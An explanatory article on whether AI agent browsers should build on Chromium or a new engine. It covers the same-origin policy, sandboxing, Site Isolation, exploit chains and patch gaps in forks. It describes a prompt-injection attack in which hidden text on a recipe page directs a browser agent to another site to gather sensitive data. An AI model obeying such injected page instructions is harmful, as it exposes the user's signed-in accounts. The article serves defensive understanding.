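# Should AI browsers be built on Chromium or on a new browser engine? Security and the needs of AI agents

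## What does it mean to build an AI browser on Chromium?

A web browser fetches pages from the internet, displays them and runs their scripts. Since 2025 several companies have added an AI model that can act as an agent, reading a page and then clicking, typing and navigating on the user's behalf. A browser with such an agent is an agentic browser, whether the maker built the agent in or the user added it as an extension. Most agentic browsers are built on Chromium, an open-source project led by Google. Google's Chrome, Microsoft's Edge, Brave, and Comet, from the AI search company Perplexity, are all built on it.

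Google lets anyone reuse Chromium's code. When Perplexity launched Comet in July 2025, *AI startups believe Google's Chrome is vulnerable to a new wave* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) quoted a Google spokesperson as saying that Chromium is free and "supports many browsers and web products". A company can therefore copy Chromium, change what it likes and release the result under a new name. Programmers call such a product a fork, or a Chromium-based browser. The phrase "built on Chromium" doesn't specify how much of the code the company changes.

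### The parts of a browser

An agentic browser has an engine, an interface around the engine, and an agent layer.

The engine is the code that fetches, interprets and draws web pages and runs their scripts. In Chromium, two components do most of this work. Blink turns a page's code into a layout on the screen. V8 runs the page's programs, which come in JavaScript, the web's ordinary scripting language, or in WebAssembly, a binary format that can run faster, according to Google's developer documentation.

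The interface is the part most people think of as the browser, including the tabs, address bar, bookmarks and settings. The Chromium project's overview of its source code places these in the top layer, the Chrome application, which uses reusable modules for features such as autofill and sign-in. Below it is the content layer, which contains the code for running pages in separate processes, and Blink runs inside those processes. Because the layers are separate, a company can rewrite the top one and leave Blink and V8 as Google ships them.

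The separation also holds while the browser runs. Chromium's *Multi-process Architecture* describes one "browser process", which runs the interface and manages everything else, and multiple "renderer processes", which handle web content and have restricted access to one another and to the rest of the system. Two protections depend on this split. The sandbox places operating-system limits on the process that runs a page, and Site Isolation puts different websites in different processes.

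The agent layer is everything a maker adds so that an AI model can work in the browser: the model, its memory, its tools and the code that connects them. Users mostly see a side panel with a chat box. The model may run on a remote server. When Chrome's agent launched, Jacobs reported in *Google introduces agentic AI browsing to Chrome with "Auto Browse"* that it streams its page interactions to Google's servers, where Gemini models process them. BrowserOS, an open-source Chromium fork, lets users run a model on their own machine instead.

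Press reports tend to treat these parts as one. For example, Axios' *OpenAI is launching a web browser called Atlas* (2025) describes Chromium as an "engine". Chromium contains both an engine and a complete browser interface, and a company can keep one without the other.

### Origins, and what a script may read

A browser usually has several sites open at once, and the user has no reason to trust all of them. CS 161's *Same-Origin Policy*, a chapter from a university computer security textbook, gives the standard example of a malicious site open in one tab and Gmail in another. The browser holds cookies that tell Gmail who the user is. These cookies, along with any other stored state that makes a website treat a request as the user's, make up a signed-in session. If scripts on the malicious page could access the Gmail tab, they could read the user's mail and send mail in the user's name.

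Browsers prevent this with the same-origin policy, which stops a script in one origin from reading the pages or data of another. An origin is the scheme, host name and port of a web address. The scheme is the part before the colon, such as `http` or its encrypted counterpart `https`. The port is a number that directs the connection to a particular service on the server. If an address leaves it out, browsers use 80 for `http` and 443 for `https`. Two addresses have the same origin only if all three parts match exactly. The path, which is everything after the host name and port, does not count.

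Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers*, work through four addresses, comparing each with the page `http://www.example.com/dir/page.html`, whose origin is (`http`, `www.example.com`, 80):

| Address | Origin | Same origin? |
|---|---|---|
| `http://www.example.com/dir/page2.html` | (`http`, `www.example.com`, 80) | Yes; only the path differs |
| `https://www.example.com/dir/page.html` | (`https`, `www.example.com`, 443) | No; scheme and port differ |
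| `http://example.com/dir/page.html` | (`http`, `example.com`, 80) | No; host name differs |
| `http://www.example.com:8080/dir/page.html` | (`http`, `www.example.com`, 8080) | No; port differs |

The third row surprises people because most would call `example.com` and `www.example.com` one website. The rule compares strings of characters, regardless of who owns the site.

The browser enforces the rule by labeling each page's scripts and data with the page's origin. When a script asks for data, the browser grants access only if the two labels are equal. This is the core of the policy, but the details differ from one browser function to another. For that reason, *Same Origin Policy*, a page from the web standards body W3C, says there is "no single same-origin policy". The common purpose is to let people visit untrusted sites without those sites interfering with their sessions on honest ones.

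The same-origin policy limits what scripts can access but does not restrict users. A user who copies an address from an email and pastes it into a shopping form moves data across origins, and browsers allow this because the user chose to do it. A browser agent doesn't fit neatly into either case, because it is software but moves data the way a person does, by reading one page and typing into another.

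### How a browser agent works

A browser agent runs an AI model in a loop. In an example from Microsoft's help page, a user asks Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's Edge browser, to order the ingredients on a recipe page. The agent layer takes a screenshot of the page and passes it to the model with the user's request. The model chooses an action, such as selecting a button, scrolling or typing a word into a search box. The browser carries out the action, and the agent layer takes a screenshot of the updated page. This repeats until the order is ready or Copilot needs the user. Copilot asks the user to supervise steps such as making a purchase or sending an email.

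Some other agents read a page's text, whereas Copilot looks at a picture of the page. Anthropic's agent, Claude, makes a "tool call" to read a page and gets the page's content back as the result. Whatever the format, the agent keeps an interaction history of the user's instructions, its observations and its responses at each step. Wang and colleagues point out that data from one website can therefore remain available to the agent after it has moved on to another.

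These agents are useful largely because they work inside the user's signed-in sessions. Copilot has access to the browser's cookies, so it is signed in to any site the user is signed in to, but Microsoft keeps it away from saved passwords, autofill data and the wallet. By contrast, *Gemini Spark now integrates with Chrome* (Coimbra and Dsilva, 2026) announced that Google's Spark agent could, with permission, use both logged-in accounts and saved passwords to carry out tasks in Chrome.

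The recipe page also illustrates prompt injection, which is text or images in a page that an AI model takes as instructions although they did not come from the user. An attacker hides text in the recipe that directs the agent to another site to collect sensitive information there. The user cannot see the text, but the model can, and it may act on it. The attack works because the model receives both the user's request and the page's content as input and has to work out which parts to follow. It can succeed even if Blink and V8 work correctly.

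### Five ways to give an agent a browser

A company that wants its model to use the web can write an extension for an existing browser, build the agent into a browser it already makes, ship a new Chromium-based browser, write a new general-purpose engine, or write a light engine only for agents. Companies have launched and discontinued products quickly since 2025, so the examples below describe them as of early December 2026.

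An extension is the smallest of these projects. The user keeps Chrome, Google maintains the engine and the interface, and the AI company supplies only an agent layer. Anthropic's Claude in Chrome, which works this way, began as a pilot in 2025, and Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* announced its availability on every paid plan. The extension can view the current page, click, type, fill out forms and move between pages using the user's existing logins. It does not yet run on other Chromium-based browsers or on phones. Users can start tasks from a side panel or, according to Anthropic's *Get started with Claude in Chrome*, from the company's separate work and coding tools.

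Google and Microsoft added agents to browsers they already had. Google's agent in Chrome, called "auto browse", opens its own tabs, marked with an animated icon, and works in them with simulated mouse and keyboard input. It launched in January 2026 as a preview for subscribers to Google's two more expensive AI plans, with a limit of 20 tasks a day on one and 200 on the other, and reached Chrome on Android in May. McNeal's *Chrome’s auto browse feature is coming to the cheaper AI Plus tier* (2026) reported on December 4 that Google had extended it to a cheaper plan, but only in the United States and India. In May, Microsoft retired "Copilot Mode" in Edge and renamed its agent from Copilot Actions to Browse with Copilot, which is available to Microsoft 365 Premium subscribers in the United States (Microsoft, *New updates to Edge across desktop and mobile*, 2026).

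An AI company that builds its own Chromium-based browser controls the interface as well as the agent layer, but it must persuade people to switch browsers and deliver Google's security fixes to its own users. Comet is the best-known of these browsers still available, though its agent has become harder to access. Cubbins (2026) reported in September, in *Perplexity just gave paying Comet subscribers another huge reason to abandon the browser*, that Perplexity now requires what it calls Computer credits for browser control. BrowserOS is also still available, and its developers now offer BrowserClaw, a browser built from the same code that outside agents such as Claude Code can control using the accounts a user has signed in to. BrowserOS describes the first as a browser "for humans" and the second as one "for AI agents". The most prominent discontinued browser is ChatGPT Atlas, which OpenAI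 launched on Chromium in October 2025 and, according to its *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work*, scheduled to stop working on August 9, 2026.

A browser forked from Chromium can also use extensions, so the two approaches overlap. Users who sued Perplexity in late November over its collection of browsing data allege that the company gathers the addresses of the sites they visit by layering software extensions on top of Chromium, according to CNA's *Perplexity AI's Comet browser snoops on users who shut off tracking feature*. If that is right, part of what makes Comet a distinct browser is built the same way as a Chrome add-on.

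Writing a new general-purpose engine means replacing Blink and V8 with code that can handle whatever a person might open, including video, 3D graphics, a bank's login page, and a site last updated in 2009. None of the products above took this route. Flavio Copes' *Kitesurf* estimates that building a modern engine from zero would take years, while Chromium already has decades of work behind it.

A light engine for agents avoids much of that work by leaving features out. It is typically a headless browser, which has no visible window and is controlled by other software, and its makers can accept that some pages will look slightly wrong or fail to work. TechRepublic's *Cloudflare Launches Kitesurf, a Lightweight Browser Built for AI Agents* names Lightpanda and Obscura as examples, along with Kitesurf, which is made by the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare. Cloudflare's *Kitesurf is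 now open source* still calls Kitesurf experimental.

### What counts as a new browser

Opponents of a new engine argue that it would throw away the many years of work Chromium's developers have put into hardening their code against hostile pages. Supporters answer that engines made for people suit agents badly because they use memory and computing power on things an AI model does not need, an argument Martinho, Constant and colleagues make in *Introducing Kitesurf*.

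People on both sides speak of "a new browser", which can mean at least four things, only one of which is a new engine. It can mean a new interface, as in Comet and BrowserOS, where an assistant sits beside pages that Chromium's engine still draws. It can mean new access rules, which settle what an agent may read and where it may take what it has read. For example, Wang and colleagues added a rule to BrowserOS that makes the agent ask the user before it writes data from one origin into a page of another. A new browser can also mean a new place to run, such as a fresh browser on a server that exists for a single task and holds none of the user's signed-in sessions. Chromium can run there too. Cloudflare's Browser Run service, which rents out headless browsers on Cloudflare's servers, starts Chromium unless the customer asks for Kitesurf.

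## Why is a long-tested engine safer than a new one?

The case for keeping Chromium's engine depends on what happens when a browser opens an attacker's page. The attacker may have bought an advertisement, broken into an ordinary site or sent the user a link. The browser downloads and processes the page's text, images and scripts, and the attacker hopes that one of them will trigger a bug in the browser's own code.

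*Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy* (Roesner and Kohlbrenner, 2026) names the sandbox and the same-origin policy as the two protections that web browser security rests on. Chromium's developers assume that attackers will sometimes defeat the code behind these protections, so they have added further barriers, which an attacker meets one after another.

### Taking over the page's process

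Chromium handles each page in a renderer process, so the attack starts there. It usually begins with memory corruption, in which a bug lets the attacker's data overwrite memory the program is using for something else. An attacker who controls what gets overwritten can often make the process run code of their choice, free of the limits that apply to ordinary scripts. *The V8 Sandbox* (2024) reports that every Chrome exploit caught in real use from 2021 to 2023 began with memory corruption in a renderer process, and that 60% of them used a flaw in V8, Chromium's JavaScript engine.

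They illustrate the problem with an invented bug. A script passes V8 a list of 101 items and calls a built-in function that replaces certain numbers with words. V8 goes through the list, checks that each position exists, and converts the item there to a number. The last item is an object with a conversion routine written by the attacker, which shrinks the list to a single item. V8 has already checked the last position, so it writes its answer there, into memory that may now belong to something else. V8's compilers can make the same wrong assumption when they turn a script into machine code, so a memory-safe programming language would not remove all such bugs.

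Chromium's defence at this point is the V8 sandbox, which works inside the renderer process and is separate from the operating-system sandbox. V8 reserves a region of memory addresses, currently one terabyte, and keeps the objects that scripts create there. Programs normally refer to an object by its full memory address, called a pointer, so an attacker who overwrites a pointer can direct the program anywhere in the process. V8 instead refers to objects in the region by their distance from its start, so a corrupted reference still leads to a place inside the region. It refers to anything outside by an entry number in a table that scripts cannot alter, so a corrupted number can only select another item in the table.

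An attacker who has corrupted V8's memory therefore needs another bug to affect the rest of the process. V8's developers estimated that the design slows typical workloads by about 1% or less. They also found that bugs in the V8 sandbox were mostly simple, such as a missing length check, and that ordinary testing tools and hardening can catch them. When they published this in 2024, they said they still had issues to fix before the sandbox would be a strong security boundary. According to the current V8 sandbox readme, the design assumes that an attacker can read memory outside the region, and aims only to prevent harmful writes.

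The V8 sandbox does not protect against bugs elsewhere in the engine. A renderer process also decodes images and parses page text, and a malformed image file can corrupt memory that V8 does not manage. The attacker may then take control of the whole process with one bug.

Attackers still find ways to run code inside Chrome's sandbox. Help Net Security's *Google fixes yet another actively exploited Chrome zero-day (CVE-2026-87491)* (2026) covers a V8 flaw that Google patched in September after someone had built a working attack on it. Google rated the flaw as medium severity and said it allowed code execution "inside the sandbox". The attacker could run code after the victim opened a page, but would also have had to escape the sandbox to reach the victim's files.

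### What a captured process can reach

Suppose the attacker now controls the renderer process for a malicious page while the user has Gmail open in another tab. The same-origin policy gives little protection inside that process, because the attacker's code can ignore or alter the checks that run there. If Gmail's page shared the process, the attacker could read the user's mail from memory.

Site Isolation prevents this by never putting the two pages in the same process. On desktop computers, Chromium locks each renderer process to one site before loading anything into it. This includes embedded pages, so an advertisement from another site runs in a separate process from the article around it. Chromium's *Site Isolation* defines a site as the scheme and registered domain, which is broader than an origin. Two subdomains of `example.com` can share a process, because some older pages depend on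 scripts in one subdomain accessing pages in another.

Separate processes would achieve little if a captured one could request another site's data and receive it. Renderer processes cannot fetch cookies or saved passwords themselves. They send requests to the browser process, which keeps its own record of which site each renderer belongs to and refuses requests that don't match. According to Chromium's *Threat Model And Defenses Against Compromised Renderers*, these checks are meant to stop a captured process from accessing other sites' cookies, passwords and stored data, and from showing a false address in the address bar. Chromium also withholds most text-like files, including web pages and PDFs, that a renderer requests from a different site, unless that site's server allows the transfer.

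The developers also list gaps in this protection, which varies by device. Images from other sites can still reach a process an attacker has taken over, because pages routinely embed them and many sites would break if they were blocked. Chromium's *Process Model and Site Isolation* lists full isolation for Windows, Mac, Linux and ChromeOS. Chrome on Android isolates only some sites, mainly those where users log in, and phones with under two gigabytes of memory get no isolation. Chrome on iPhones, which uses Apple's WebKit engine, also lacks it. An AI company that ships a Chromium-based browser on every platform will therefore not have the same protection on each.

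Site Isolation also protects against attacks that don't rely on a bug in Chromium. Spectre attacks on processors let a script infer the contents of its own process's memory from tiny timing differences. Chrome's developers turned Site Isolation on for all desktop sites in Chrome 67, largely in response to such attacks. By Chrome 77, they had extended it to protect against an attacker who fully controls a renderer process. They estimated that Site Isolation increased memory use in Chrome 67 by 10 to 13% with many tabs open.

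The operating-system sandbox protects the computer in the same way that Site Isolation protects other sites. Chromium's *Sandbox* sets out the design as it works on Windows, and one of its stated principles is to treat everything in the sandbox as malicious from almost the moment the process starts. Four Windows features do most of the work:

- An access token, the record Windows consults when a program asks to open something, lists what the process may use. Chromium strips the renderer's token so far that Windows refuses nearly every request.
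- A job object, which sets limits on a whole process, bars the renderer from the clipboard and from starting other programs.
- An invisible desktop keeps the renderer from sending messages to the windows of other programs, an old way of taking them over.
- An integrity level ranks how far Windows trusts a process, and renderers have the lowest.

A renderer requests the resources it still needs from the browser process, which obtains them and passes them back if the rules permit. The sandbox cannot protect everything. For example, drives formatted with the old FAT file system have no access rules, so a compromised renderer could read and write files there if it guessed their names.

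### Getting out of the sandbox

The obvious next target is the browser process. It runs without a sandbox, as Chromium's *chrome://sandbox Diagnostics for Windows* confirms, because it has to save files, open windows and control the other processes. It also has to accept hundreds of kinds of messages from renderers, and it might mishandle any of them when a captured renderer is the sender.

SecurityWeek's *Chrome Sandbox Escape Earns Researcher $250,000* describes a flaw of this sort, CVE-2025-4609, in Mojo, the system that carries messages between Chromium's processes. A researcher known as Micky reported it with a demonstration that escaped the sandbox and opened the computer's calculator 70 to 80% of the time. A real attacker could have started any other program instead.

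Many escapes rely on a use-after-free bug, in which a program frees a block of memory but keeps a pointer to it. The attacker fills the freed block with their own data, and when the program later follows the old pointer, it treats that data as its own. MiraclePtr, a replacement for ordinary pointers in Chromium's C++ code, counts the pointers that still refer to each block. If the program frees a block while the count is above zero, the memory allocator fills the block with a fixed pattern and holds it back from reuse, so the attacker can't put data there.

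Google's developers rewrote more than 15,000 pointers to use MiraclePtr, which they expected to protect against about half of the use-after-free bugs in the browser process (Google, *Use-after-freedom*, 2022). Chromium's guide to MiraclePtr now lists it as active on all major desktop systems and Android, in every process except renderers. It therefore makes it harder for an attacker to escape from a renderer, but doesn't stop the attacker from taking over the renderer in the first place. Chromium's developers trust it enough that they no longer count the bugs it covers as security bugs.

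MiraclePtr cannot help when the browser process carries out a request it should have rejected. Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026) describes a flaw of this kind, found by an AI system, that let a compromised renderer make the browser process read files on the user's computer. The flaw had been in the code for more than 13 years.

Chromium's developers also try to keep dangerous code out of the browser process, using a test they explain in *The Rule Of 2*. Code may have at most two of these properties: it handles untrustworthy input, is written in a language such as C++ that permits memory corruption, and runs with high privilege. The security team will generally reject a change that has all three. Code in the browser process has high privilege because that process can do anything the user can do.

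Chromium's handling of PNG images is an example of the rule. The format is complicated, and the C library that reads it has had memory corruption bugs. If the browser process needs an image from a web page, a sandboxed process first decodes the PNG and passes on a plain grid of pixels. A malicious PNG may take over the sandboxed process, but the attacker can then send the browser process only a simple structure that is much easier to check. Chromium breaks the rule in places. Its developers give the example of the process that handles network traffic on Windows, which they describe as C++ code that reads untrusted data and does not run in a sandbox by default.

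An attacker who takes over the browser process has the same access to files and accounts on the computer as the user. Controlling the whole machine, including other people's accounts, usually takes another bug in the operating system. Some attackers skip the browser process and attack the operating system's kernel, its most privileged part, directly from the renderer. Code in the Windows sandbox can always make some calls to the kernel, and a flaw in how the kernel handles one of them can let an attacker bypass every sandbox restriction. Chromium blocks renderers from the part of the Windows kernel that handles windows and graphics, which reduces the amount of kernel code they can attack.

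The number of bugs an attacker needs depends on the route. *The V8 Heap Sandbox* (2024), a conference talk, lists three for an attack through scripts: one in V8, one in the V8 sandbox and one in Chromium's main sandbox. An attack through an image may take two. A few bugs let a web page compromise the browser process directly, without first taking over a renderer. Chromium's *Severity Guidelines for Security Issues* rate these critical, the top category, along with complete exploit chains. They normally give the next rating down, high, to a bug that gives control of a renderer and to a sandbox escape that works only from a captured renderer.

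Google pays outside researchers far more for a way out of the sandbox around a page's process than for a way into that process, which suggests that getting out is harder. Help Net Security's *Google quadruples Chrome bug bounty base pay* (2026) lists up to $8,000 for a memory write in a renderer, $5,000 for a flaw in the V8 sandbox, and up to $20,000 for a controlled write in the browser process triggered from a web page. For a full chain, Help Net Security's *Google to pay up to $1.5 million* (2026) gave a maximum of $250,000, with about as much again for defeating MiraclePtr. These payments also reflect what Google wants to learn about, so they are only a loose measure of difficulty.

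Containment sometimes fails. Okdiario's *Hasta 20.000 dólares por un solo error* (2026) reports that Google's spring rules limited the full-chain bonuses to four, and Google had awarded all four by October. The bonus was slightly smaller for chains that relied on MojoJS, a testing feature that gives a page some of the powers of a captured renderer, so some of the four may not have started from an ordinary web page.

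### The argument for reuse

A browser engine has to run code written by attackers, because it cannot know in advance which pages are hostile. The Rule of 2 describes almost everything a browser does as handling untrustworthy input. Limiting an agent to a short list of trusted sites would not remove the risk, since those sites carry advertisements and comments from strangers. A general-purpose agent is more exposed than a careful person because it follows search results to pages its user never chose.

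Such code will also contain exploitable bugs. Chromium's developers counted the potentially exploitable bugs in renderer code for five consecutive releases, Chrome 69 to 73. Counting only bugs that they found or that others reported to them, they got 10, 5, 13, 13 and 15. They concluded that a determined attacker will be able to take over a renderer, and designed the rest of the browser on that assumption. As recently as November, Kovacs (2026), in *Chrome Update Patches Exploited XML Zero-Day, Eighth This Year*, reported that attackers were already exploiting a use-after-free in Chrome's XML code.

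If bugs are unavoidable, the damage each one can do becomes more important, and Chromium's layers greatly reduce that damage. *Browser Security* (Reis, Barth and Pizano, 2009) gives this as a reason for Chrome's original design, in which a sandbox around the engine makes flaws in the engine less severe. A bug in the image decoder could expose the user's mail and files, but Site Isolation and the sandbox limit the exposure to the site whose page displays the image.

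The evidence that long testing makes an engine safer is more mixed. Supporters of Chromium often point to its age, and Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, writes that the browser has been advancing web security for "well over 15 years". During that time its developers have run fuzzers, programs that feed software huge numbers of malformed inputs, and have paid outsiders to report bugs. Yet they said that the number of renderer bugs held steady despite years of fuzzing, rewards and training. A steady count could hide an improvement, because Chromium grew in the same period and more people were looking for flaws. But the count does not support the idea that Chromium's engine has been tested until few bugs remain, and a sandbox escape that survived for 13 years is evidence against it.

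Testing has had clearer success with some kinds of bug and some pieces of code. V8's developers say that bugs like their shrinking-list example have mostly disappeared, thanks to better fuzzers and more attention from researchers. The Rule of 2 makes an exception for a text-matching library called RE2, partly because people have tested it against hostile input for years. The barriers are also easier to test than the engine behind them. V8 has a test mode that gives a script full control of memory inside the V8 sandbox and reports any attempt to write outside it, so testers can look for a way past the barrier without first finding a V8 bug.

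A new engine lacks this history, but it can still be contained. Chromium's Windows sandbox uses access tokens and job objects, which Windows makes available to every developer, and Chromium's own advice is to rely on the operating system for security instead of inventing something new. A small team could run its engine in a locked-down process from the first day. It would find the browser-specific parts harder to reproduce, such as the checks on every message that a compromised renderer might send. V8's developers worked on their sandbox for almost three years and made hundreds of changes before they considered it more than experimental. A team that planned such protections from the start would avoid the work of adding them to old code, but nobody would yet have spent years trying to break them.

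Reusing Chromium is therefore safer as a starting point, mostly because it limits the damage its bugs can do. A company can lose this advantage by shipping a browser with the sandbox disabled, which a command-line switch allows, or by using a mode for testing and some older Android devices that runs everything in a single process, where the sandbox cannot work. Either choice keeps Chromium's bugs but removes much of the protection against them. The company also has to deliver Google's fixes promptly, since attackers can study a published fix to learn how the bug works.

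### Attack surface, bugs and containment

Chromium has a very large attack surface, though people who favour it sometimes say otherwise. It contains tens of millions of lines of code, and a web page can reach much of it, including video decoders, fonts, 3D graphics and file formats that few sites still use. Its developers write that reasoning about how all its parts behave together is "nearly impossible", which is one reason they built a sandbox that does not depend on understanding them. A light engine that leaves out video and 3D graphics has a smaller attack surface, and its makers are right to count that as an advantage.

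A company that builds on Chromium adds less untested code because it does not have to write an engine. It also gets the containment that already surrounds Chromium's engine. Neither benefit has much to do with how much code a hostile page can reach.

Three quantities affect how safe a browser is, and a browser can do well on one and badly on another. They are the size of the attack surface, the density of bugs (the number of exploitable bugs in a given amount of code), and the depth of containment (measured by how often an attacker who has exploited a bug can go on to control the computer). The numbers in this table are invented to show how the three combine.

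| | Chromium-like engine | Light new engine, no sandbox | Light new engine, sandboxed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code a page can reach | 10 million lines | 1 million lines | 1 million lines |
| Exploitable bugs per million lines | 2 | 10 | 10 |
| Exploitable bugs | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| Share that lead to control of the computer | 1 in 20 | All | 1 in 10 |
| Bugs that lead to control of the computer | 1 | 10 | 1 |

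In this example the new engine has five times as many bugs per line, but only half as many in total because it is much smaller. Without a sandbox it is still ten times as dangerous as Chromium, because every bug gives the attacker control of the computer. With a sandbox half as good as Chromium's, it is equally dangerous. These results depend on invented figures, and no one has good measurements for the last two rows of a real comparison. But the example does show why neither a new engine's low line count nor Chromium's age is enough to settle which is safer.

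The multiplication also treats every bug as a separate attempt, but an attacker who has found one way out of the sandbox can use it with every renderer bug until Google fixes the escape. Attacks on a well-contained browser are therefore likely to cluster in short periods when renderer bugs are very dangerous, separated by long periods when they do limited harm. The table counts only attacks that take control of the computer. A bug that exposes the user's accounts on other sites can be nearly as serious, and Site Isolation reduces that harm even when the attacker never reaches the user's files.

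### Would attackers ignore a rare engine?

One reasonable objection is that attackers write exploits for browsers that many people use, so a browser with an unusual engine and a few thousand users might be safer in practice, however weak its defences. An exploit usually depends on one engine's exact memory layout, so an attack built for V8 will normally fail against an engine that shares no code with it.

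An obscure engine can protect its users from some attacks. A criminal who puts an exploit in an advertisement wants it to work on as many visitors as possible, and developing it costs the same whether it reaches a thousand computers or a hundred million, so it makes sense to target Chrome and ignore the rest. Someone who uses an obscure engine for casual browsing may well meet fewer working exploits than someone who uses Chrome. Users of other Chromium-based browsers get no such benefit, because their browsers share the code that the exploit targets. Each of the Chrome flaws that attackers exploited this year was potentially a flaw in Edge, Brave and Comet as well.

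Having few users does not protect a browser when the attacker has already chosen the victim. A spy who wants one diplomat's mail, or a thief who wants access to one company's payment system, cares only about the browser the victim uses. If that browser is up-to-date Chrome, the attacker needs a chain of bugs of the kind for which Google has offered $250,000. If it is a new engine with weak containment, one bug in an image decoder may be enough, and fewer people will have looked for that bug. Similarly, Chromium's developers still rate a critical flaw as critical when it affects only Linux users, a small share of Chrome's users.

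A new engine also loses any protection it gets from being rare if its product succeeds, and an AI company that builds one for its agents presumably wants millions of people to use them. Agents may attract attackers well before then because of what they can reach. An agent that works in a user's signed-in sessions may have access to mail, shopping and work accounts together, so hijacking it would give an attacker more than hijacking a browser used for reading the news. Agents are also easy to lure, because an attacker can publish a page that answers a common question and wait for them to open it, without having to persuade a person to click.

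AI has also weakened the economic argument. Obscurity protects a browser only while attacking its few users costs more than it earns, and AI is lowering that cost. Last spring Google withdrew its special bonuses for demonstrating code execution in renderers, explaining that AI had made such demonstrations almost routine, according to Okdiario. AI can learn from years of published Chrome exploits, so it may be less effective against an unfamiliar engine. But an unfamiliar engine is also likely to contain simpler mistakes, and its source code may be public.

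A rarely used engine also gives security researchers little reason to look for bugs. Those who report bugs in Chromium do so partly because Google pays them and partly because finding a flaw in Chrome builds their reputation. Flaws in a rarely used engine are therefore more likely to remain until an attacker finds them.

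## Does a browser built on Chromium keep Chromium's security?

A browser built on Chromium keeps Chromium's security only as long as its maker keeps adding Google's security fixes. A company that copies Chromium gets the sandbox, Site Isolation and all the security fixes Google has made so far, but also the bugs nobody has found yet. As Google finds those bugs, it publishes the fixes in Chromium's code, where the company can pick them up and attackers can use them to target browsers that haven't been updated.

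### The patch gap

The patch gap is the time between a security fix becoming public and users running a version that contains it. The gap matters because a fix also reveals the bug. In V8's example, a list shrinks while a function is still working through it, and the fix might be one added line that rechecks the list's length after every conversion. Anyone who reads that line learns which function had the flaw and roughly what a script must do to trigger it, without searching millions of other lines.

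Google's *Stable Channel Update for Desktop* (2026), the release notes for each new version, warns that bug reports may stay closed until most users have the update. This is meant to limit what attackers learn, but the changed code is public. Security researchers call an attack on an already fixed flaw an n-day exploit, while a zero-day exploit uses a flaw that has no fix yet.

AI has made n-day exploits easier to develop. Litty (2026) writes in *Browser Security in the Age of Mythos* that researchers mostly stop once they can crash the browser, and that turning a crash into a reliable attack used to take time and specialist skill. Language models now reduce the need for both.

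Chrome itself has a patch gap. In its security summary for the last quarter of 2019, Google reported cutting the median time from fix to release from 33 days in Chrome 76 to 15 in Chrome 78, according to TechRadar's *Google will get faster at releasing Chrome security patches*. This June's release notes give the date of each bug report, which allows a rough check on the most serious bugs. The June 11 update fixed five critical bugs that Google's own staff or tools had reported between May 26 and May 30, so the fixes cannot have been public for more than 16 days before Chrome shipped them. For one critical bug in the June 16 update, the limit is five days.

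A fork adds steps to the update process. Its maker has to merge Google's changes, resolve conflicts with its own code, build and test the result, and send it to users, who then have to restart the browser. An AI company that ships only an extension avoids this work because Google updates the browser.

### Google's faster pace

Browsers built on Chromium have far more security fixes to merge this year. In a July account of how AI had changed its security work, Google said that Chrome 149 and Chrome 150 together fixed 1,072 security bugs, more than the previous 23 stable releases combined (Help Net Security, *AI takes a bigger role in finding Chrome vulnerabilities*, 2026). Google built the system behind much of this work around its Gemini models in early 2026, then added models from other developers and a knowledge base of Chrome's past flaws. One of the system's early finds was the sandbox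 escape that had survived for more than 13 years.

Google says the higher count reflects better searching and "is not a sign of failure", which is fair because the bugs already existed. It also means that every Chromium-based browser released before this summer contained many of them, and a fork that stopped merging Chromium's updates in the spring now has more than a thousand known vulnerabilities whose fixes are public.

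AI also catches some bugs before release. Models that scan new code changes blocked more than 20 vulnerabilities in May, according to Android Authority's *Google is rebuilding Chrome security using AI to catch hidden vulnerabilities* (2026).

To get fixes to users sooner, Google began a trial of two security releases a week instead of one. TechRadar's *Google Chrome will now ship security updates every two weeks* (2026) reports that on September 8 Google also moved Chrome's main releases, known as milestones, from a four-week to a two-week cycle. The shorter cycle helps because Google decides by severity which fixes go into the current release, so less urgent fixes may wait in the public code until the next milestone.

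An update does little until the user restarts the browser, and people put that off. Google is developing "dynamic patching", which would use Chromium's division into processes to replace the renderer processes and the graphics process with new versions while the rest of the browser keeps running. A fix to the browser process would presumably still need a restart. On Macs, Chrome can now restart itself silently when it has no open windows.

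Microsoft, Mozilla and Brave are also speeding up their releases. Smaller browser makers will fall behind unless they speed up too. Last spring, a team that merged Chromium's changes every four weeks, on the day of a Chrome milestone, kept up with every milestone. On the same schedule, it would now be one milestone behind half the time.

### How many fixed bugs does a slow fork carry?

Litty lists seven Chrome updates from May 12 to June 16 that fixed more than 800 security bugs. Litty is chief information security officer at Menlo Security, a browser-security company, and the article recommends running web pages away from the user's computer, so the numbers should be checked against Google's release notes. For the earlier updates, the figures below come from copies of those notes on the website of Mondoo, a security company. One of these copies, *CHROME 2026 05 05* (2026), covers a release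 that Litty's list leaves out.

| Update (2026) | Fixes in Litty's list | Fixes in the release notes | Notes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 5 | not listed | 127 | Mondoo |
| May 12 | 79 | 79 | Mondoo |
| May 19 | 16 | 16 | Mondoo |
| May 27 | 151 | 151 | Mondoo |
| June 2 | 429 | 429 | Mondoo |
| June 8 | 74 | 74 | Mondoo |
| June 11 | 27 | 28 | Google |
| June 16 | 33 | 33 | Google |
| Total from May 12 | 809 | 810 | |

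Litty's list is off by one bug. The notes also confirm that each of the seven updates fixed at least one critical flaw.

These counts make it possible to estimate what a slow fork is missing. Chrome shipped 810 fixes in the 42 days after May 5, or about 19.3 a day. Suppose a fork takes in everything Google has released once every four weeks. Just after an update it lacks no fixes. Just before the next one it lacks 28 days' worth, about 540. The average is half of that:

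19.3 fixes a day × 28 days ÷ 2 ≈ 270 fixes

Counting from May 12 instead leaves 35 days, which raises the rate to 23 a day and the average to 324. A reasonable round number is 300. The figures below apply the lower rate to other schedules.

| The fork updates every | Average number of fixes missing | Missing just before an update |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 days | 34 | 68 |
| 1 week | 68 | 135 |
| 2 weeks | 135 | 270 |
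| 4 weeks | 270 | 540 |
| 8 weeks | 540 | 1,080 |

The estimate assumes that fixes arrive at a steady rate and become public the day Chrome ships them, that the fork contains every bug, that its maker ships each update without delay, and that users install it at once.

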